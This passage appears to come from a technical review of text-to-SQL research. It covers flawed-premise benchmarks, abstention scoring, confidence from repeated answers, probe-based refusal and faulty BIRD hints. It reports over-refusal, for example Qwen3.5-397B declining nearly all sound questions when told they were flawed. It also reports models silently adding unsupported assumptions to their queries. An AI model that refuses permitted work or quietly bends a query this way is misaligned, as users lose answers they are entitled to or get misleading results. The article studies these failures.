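This query runs, uses real columns and returns three real orders. Only the SQL shows that the model turned "and" into "or", and the owner can't read SQL. Most of the tests in earlier sections wouldn't help, because they need a reference query, and a question with a false premise normally has none.

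*Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic, partly because the users didn't know what the database contained.

### PremiseSQL: flawed questions and their originals

In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took questions from Spider and BIRD and introduced one flaw into each. Their benchmark pairs each of 1,800 flawed questions, 200 for each of nine types of flaw, with its original.

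GPT-5.1 wrote most of the flawed versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and then human reviewers rejected unsuitable ones, leaving 2,248 of 15,192 candidates for the researchers to choose from. For one type of flaw, missing tables or columns, the researchers left the question unchanged and removed part of the schema it needs.

The last column of the table gives the average share of flaws that 16 models detected after a warning that the question might contain errors.

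| Category | Flaw | Example | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear expression | Ambiguity | "What are all the titles?", when songs and albums both have titles | 24.2 |
| Unclear expression | Unclear intent | What "the situation" is with some users' followers | 19.3 |
| Contradiction | Within the question | An episode that both won and lost the same award | 97.2 |
| Contradiction | With the schema | An actor's email address, which no table stores | 92.3 |
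| Missing premise | Missing condition | Coin prices on "that day", with no day given | 61.1 |
| Missing premise | Missing tables or columns | A character's superpowers, with no table linking the two | 58.6 |
| Missing premise | Undefined concept | A patient's "serious" allergies, with no record of severity | 75.7 |
| Beyond the database | Impossible in SQL | The number of tweets next Wednesday | 90.0 |
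| Beyond the database | Outside knowledge | Films with an Oscar nomination, which the database doesn't record | 86.1 |

Models detected nearly all the contradictions but few of the vague questions. Similarly, the models in ABISS treated about half of its ambiguous questions as answerable. Saxer and colleagues found a similar pattern with 80 questions about a cancer-research database. With their best prompt, Llama 3.3 70B detected nearly all the questions about missing columns, but only half of those about missing values and three in ten of those that could refer to several columns. Each type had only ten questions. A model can detect a missing column from the schema, but the schema doesn't list the values.

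Whether a missing value makes a question unanswerable is debatable. Saxer and colleagues count a question about Martian cancer tissue as unanswerable. Lin and colleagues treat "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" as valid. They mark Claude Opus 5.5 wrong for declining to write a query because Roma wasn't in the rows it read. When the name is missing, a query that returns nothing is correct, but a user would probably also want to know that the name isn't in the table.

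#### Three prompts

Lin and colleagues gave each model both versions of every question with three prompts. The ordinary prompt asks for SQL and a short explanation, and allows the model to return no query. The warning prompt adds that the question may contain errors and that the model must check whether it is valid. The assertion prompt tells the model that the question is flawed and contains incorrect premises, which is false for the original questions.

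GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses to flawed questions, and their grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 2,160. The table gives averages across the 16 models, in percent. The abstention score gives full credit for writing no SQL and half credit for a partial refusal.

| Measure | Ordinary | Warning | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions: flaw detected | 31.9 | 67.2 | 93.1 |
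| Flawed questions: type of flaw identified | 31.1 | 61.9 | 79.0 |
| Flawed questions: abstention score | 17.7 | 63.5 | 93.6 |
| Originals: SQL written | 98.8 | 90.3 | 52.3 |
| Originals: judged valid | not asked | 82.6 | 32.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49.2% of the flaws, while LLaMA 4 Maverick detected only 14.7%. Newer GPT and Claude models did better than older ones. Detection rose from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected only 24.7%, compared with 42.2% for the older DeepSeek V3.2.

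The abstention score is well below the detection rate because models often used the explanation to mention a problem but wrote the query anyway. An application that shows the user only the result would hide that remark.

Some of these queries do little harm. For "What are all the titles?", Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the ambiguity and returned the titles of both songs and albums. It received no credit for abstention on the benchmark, though many users would prefer this answer to a refusal. The query that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote for episodes that had both won and lost an award should return nothing.

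The allergy question shows the more dangerous kind of error. The database had no severity field, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted allergies whose description contained "serious" or "severe", and GPT-5.4 counted all the patient's allergies. GPT-5.4 did mention the missing field in its explanation. When asked about next Wednesday's tweets, LLaMA 4 Maverick counted the tweets from past Wednesdays.

Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found that the model had added an unsupported assumption of this kind in 72.6% of them. Added assumptions appeared in 81.0% of failures with the ordinary prompt but in 31.1% with the assertion prompt. Misuse of the supplied context, such as treating a few sample rows as the whole table, rose from 1.5% to 58.1%. Prompting a model to look for a flaw can lead it to report one that doesn't exist.

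#### Scrutiny or obedience

The paired originals reveal how much of the improvement was real. This table shows six of the models, again in percent.

| Model | Flaws detected, warning | SQL for originals, warning | Flaws detected, assertion | SQL for originals, assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71.7 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 70.6 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
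| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.8 | 45.5 | 97.8 | 14.9 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 58.6 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.3 | 73.7 | 96.8 | 0.4 |

With the assertion prompt, Qwen3.5-397B refused to write SQL for nearly every question, flawed or not, so its 96.8% flaw detection rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. It wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the original, unflawed questions, or about seven out of 1,800. In one case it refused to count Wednesday's tweets because the schema didn't show how the table spelled "Wednesday".

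A simple way to separate scrutiny from obedience is to subtract the share of sound questions that a model calls flawed from the share of flawed ones:

$$\text{discrimination} = \Pr(\text{called flawed} \mid \text{flawed}) - \Pr(\text{called flawed} \mid \text{sound})$$

Subtracting the share of original questions called flawed from the share of flawed questions detected gives 0 for a model that rejects everything and 1 for perfect judgement. On the averages above, this score is about 0.50 (0.672 − 0.174) with the warning prompt and about 0.25 (0.931 − 0.679) with the assertion prompt, if every original that a model didn't judge valid counts as called flawed. The stronger assertion prompt raised detection by 26 points but halved the models' ability to tell flawed questions from originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell much less, from about 0.70 to 0.63.

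A model that writes SQL may still have accepted the false claim that the question is flawed. After being given this claim, LLaMA 4 Maverick judged only 36.3% of the original questions valid but wrote queries for 97.4% of the originals.

Models may be right to reject some of the original questions, since audits have found many ambiguous questions and faulty references in BIRD. These flaws can't explain why SQL generation fell from 90.3% to 52.3%, because only the prompt changed, not the questions.

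The models also refused many questions they would have answered correctly, and these made up roughly two-thirds of the lost answers. On 1,726 original questions with a usable reference result, the share answered correctly fell from 71.3% with the ordinary prompt to 39.9% with the assertion. Among the queries that models did write, the share that were correct rose only from 72.2% to 76.2%.

### What a refusal costs

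A system that never refuses gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether that is better depends on how much a wrong answer hurts. Suppose each right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. With $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers shown,

$$\text{score} = R - L \times W$$

Ordinary execution accuracy corresponds to $L = 0$, so guessing cannot lower it. Saxer and colleagues describe a hospital-records competition, EHRSQL 2024, which penalised both incorrect SQL and attempts to answer unanswerable questions.

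*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) provides real counts for such a calculation. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer each question five times and showed the first answer only if a confidence score was high enough. On 983 Spider questions, 910 first answers were right and 73 were wrong. The table compares three policies and counts an answer as withheld if the system would show it with a warning.

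| Policy | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Score, $L = 1$ | Score, $L = 5$ | Score, $L = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 910 | 73 | **837** | 545 | −550 |
| Show if at least four of the five results agree | 849 | 40 | 809 | **649** | 49 |
| Also require that no automatic check objects | 692 | 31 | 661 | 537 | **72** |

Showing every answer is the best policy until a wrong answer does about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The strictest policy is best only when that ratio exceeds about 17, because its extra checks hold back 157 right answers to stop nine wrong ones. An owner filling in a tax return should therefore choose a stricter policy than one looking for a rough sales figure.

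Showing a single answer with probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile if $p > L/(1+L)$, which is about 83% for $L = 5$ and 95% for $L = 20$. The rule needs a reliable estimate of $p$, which is hard to get.

#### Confidence from repeated answers

Venkat and Anjali work for Numberz.ai, which sells the system they tested, and they found that its original confidence score performed poorly. That score combined several checks, such as whether the tables exist, whether the numbers in the written answer appear in the query result, and whether the five attempts agree. On BIRD, the system used the score to withhold answers, and it withheld 35.7% of the right ones and 43.7% of the wrong ones. Answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 were right only 36.5% of the time.

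Most of the useful information came from agreement. If $R_0$ is the result shown to the user and $R_1$ to $R_4$ are the results of the other attempts, the agreement is

$$A = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4} \mathbb{1}[R_k \simeq R_0]$$

where $\simeq$ allows for extra columns and small differences in rounding. The original score discarded much of this signal because any unsupported claim in the accompanying text pulled it down. One answer remarked that super strength "appears frequently in the dataset" on the basis of a single count. The remark was careless, but such remarks reveal little about whether the answer itself is right.

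Venkat and Anjali measured the scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5. On Spider, the original score reached 0.566 and agreement alone reached 0.749. A new rule, which they had set before the test, combined agreement with the other checks and reached 0.725. It withheld 8.8% of right answers, compared with 49.0% for the original score, but it also withheld fewer of the wrong ones.

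GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and people checked only ten of its decisions on Spider. Plain execution accuracy counts only 68.9% of the Spider answers as right, compared with 92.6% under GPT-5.4's grading. Agreement still beat the original score when execution accuracy was used, 0.651 to 0.551, but the values of $L$ at which one policy overtakes another would change.

Checking whether attempts agree can't reveal a mistake that they all repeat. At least four attempts agreed on 40 of the 73 wrong Spider answers, and on 107 of the 249 wrong answers in a repeat of the BIRD test. The paper gives the example of a company that stopped filling in its location column years ago and now records the state in each site's code. A query on the old column finds only two of the 213 sites in one state, and a model could easily write that query five times.

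Using one answer per question from a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to break ties in agreement raised AUROC on Spider from 0.749 to 0.800. But ABISS found that different models often favour the same reading of an ambiguous question, so they may also repair a flawed question in the same way. The Spider and BIRD questions were all meant to be answerable, so this study doesn't measure how well agreement works on flawed premises. Agreement could be less reliable there, because five answers that repair a question in the same way would count as high confidence.

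### Refusing before writing a query

Another approach makes the decision before the model has written any SQL. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, trained a small network, a probe, to read the hidden states from a middle layer and estimate the probability $\hat{p}$ that the question is answerable. The system refuses if

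$$\hat{p} < \tau$$

and otherwise lets the model write the query. The operator chooses the threshold $\tau$, so a hospital can set it higher than a shop and accept more needless refusals.

Most of a text-to-SQL prompt is schema, and one word of the question may be the clue that something is missing. The researchers therefore gave the probe a gate that learns to give less weight to irrelevant parts of the input. On TriageSQL, a set of answerable and unanswerable database questions, the full probe scored 87.1% F1, compared with 70.4% for the simplest kind of probe.

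The researchers tested it with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. These are the F1 scores for Qwen, alongside two alternatives: SAPLMA, an older probe, and DeepSeek-Chat, a larger model that was simply prompted to judge whether each question was answerable.

| Test set | LatentRefusal | SAPLMA | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business questions from a private data set | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
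| AMBROSIA (ambiguous questions) | 80.9 | 81.2 | 70.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 88.6 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| TriageSQL | 87.1 | 82.6 | 77.8 |

Each test set has 300 examples, so differences of one or two points mean little. The largest gain over SAPLMA is on SQuAD 2.0, which doesn't involve databases. On TriageSQL, the probe had 99.8% recall and 77.2% precision, so it caught nearly every question it should refuse, but nearly a quarter of its refusals were unnecessary.

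Speed is a clearer advantage. Processing the prompt once takes about 52 milliseconds, and the probe adds about 2, while a method that samples ten answers takes at least ten times as long. The probe also avoids running a doubtful query to see whether the results agree.

The probe needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies normally don't provide when they sell a model through an online service. It also needs training for each new setting, though about 300 labelled examples and ten minutes on one graphics processor were enough. Ren and colleagues found that it could miss near matches, such as a question about revenue when the database has only gross profit. A low probability also doesn't show what is missing, so the system would need a second step to explain the refusal.

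### Missing, wrong and leaking hints

*SEED* (Yun and Lee, 2025) reports that all but one of the top 30 entries on BIRD's leaderboard in 2025 used the benchmark's written hints. A review of all 1,534 development questions for the paper found that 148 (9.65%) had no hint and 105 (6.84%) had an incorrect one. The corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev described earlier changes 19.4% of the hints, so the number of faulty hints found depends on how strict the reviewer is.

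Some wrong hints contain small mistakes, such as giving a card's status as `restricted` when the table stores `Restricted`. Others point to the wrong column, such as the one for hero names when the question asks for superheroes' full names. Yun and Lee also count superfluous information as an error. For example, the hint for a question about double bonds lists the codes for 15 chemical elements that the question doesn't need.

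#### When the hint is absent

Removing every hint lowers accuracy sharply. The table also shows results with hints from SEED, Yun and Lee's program, which looks up likely values in the database and has a model write the hint.

| System | BIRD's hints (%) | No hints (%) | SEED's hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS with GPT-4o mini | 63.04 | 54.69 | 56.26 |
| RSL-SQL with GPT-4o | 65.78 | 54.50 | 58.28 |
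| CodeS 15B | 55.35 | 44.39 | 56.78 |
| DAIL-SQL with GPT-4 | 56.32 | 35.46 | 51.63 |

These models are older, and agents that explore the database may depend less on hints. SEED's results suggest that a system can find much of the missing information itself. Of BIRD's four kinds of hint, only instructions for calculations contain knowledge that usually isn't in the database or its documentation.

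A hint can also give away part of the answer. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the highest rate of free school meals in Alameda County. Its hint gives the rate as `Free Meal Count (K-12)` divided by `Enrollment (K-12)`, and the reference query starts with exactly that expression. The paper reports heavy overlap of this kind throughout BIRD's development set.

Some of this is legitimate, because a company has to define its own rates and a system can't guess them. But a user who asks about free school meals wouldn't normally know the names of the two columns, and finding them is part of the system's job.

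To see how much the leaked answers helped, Nan and colleagues tested versions of CodeS that had trained with and without hints.

| Model | Trained and tested with hints (%) | Trained with hints, tested without leakage (%) | Trained without hints, tested without leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS 1B | 50.46 | 34.81 | 37.61 |
| CodeS 3B | 55.02 | 40.35 | 42.57 |
| CodeS 7B | 57.17 | 41.72 | 44.98 |

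The models trained with hints lost about 15 points. In the test without leakage, they also scored 2 to 3 points below the models trained without them. Most of the loss therefore comes from the missing information, but a small part seems to come from the models having learned to rely on it.

#### When the hint is wrong

The drops above don't measure the damage from a false hint, though they are often cited as a sign of how much hints matter. To test that damage more directly, Yun and Lee corrected the 105 faulty hints by hand and ran four sizes of CodeS on the same questions before and after the corrections.

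| Model | Faulty hint (%) | Corrected hint (%) | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS 15B | 44.76 | 54.29 | 10 |
| CodeS 7B | 44.76 | 55.24 | 11 |
| CodeS 3B | 43.81 | 51.43 | 8 |
| CodeS 1B | 37.14 | 46.67 | 10 |

Ten questions are a lot out of 105, but they change the score on the full development set by only about 0.7 points. The test also didn't include the same 105 questions without hints, so we can't tell whether a wrong hint is worse than none or just less useful than a correct one. Stronger models might detect that the hint conflicts with the data, or they might follow it more closely.

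Nan and colleagues provide indirect evidence about misleading hints. Hints about formulas and functions raised accuracy when the accompanying information about columns and values was right, but lowered it when an imperfect automatic search supplied that information. Their program, DIVER, explores a database and writes hints. On BIRD, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.14% without hints to 42.96%. On Spider, where the questions rarely need help, its longer hints lowered the accuracy of DIN-SQL, a prompting method, from 82.9% to 79.4%.

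PremiseSQL provides the best controlled test of a false statement in the prompt. Telling models that its original questions were flawed, when they were in fact sound, cut the share for which models wrote SQL from 90.3% to 52.3%. This false hint was about the question rather than the data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a wrong column or formula. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a capable model will ignore a plainly wrong hint.

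A program can check some hints before the model sees them. It can search the status column for `restricted`, find no rows and suggest `Restricted`. It has no similar way to catch the shop's hint that "paid" means the sum of `amount`, because that column exists and summing it causes no error. Someone who knows the business has to read that hint and notice the missing condition on status.
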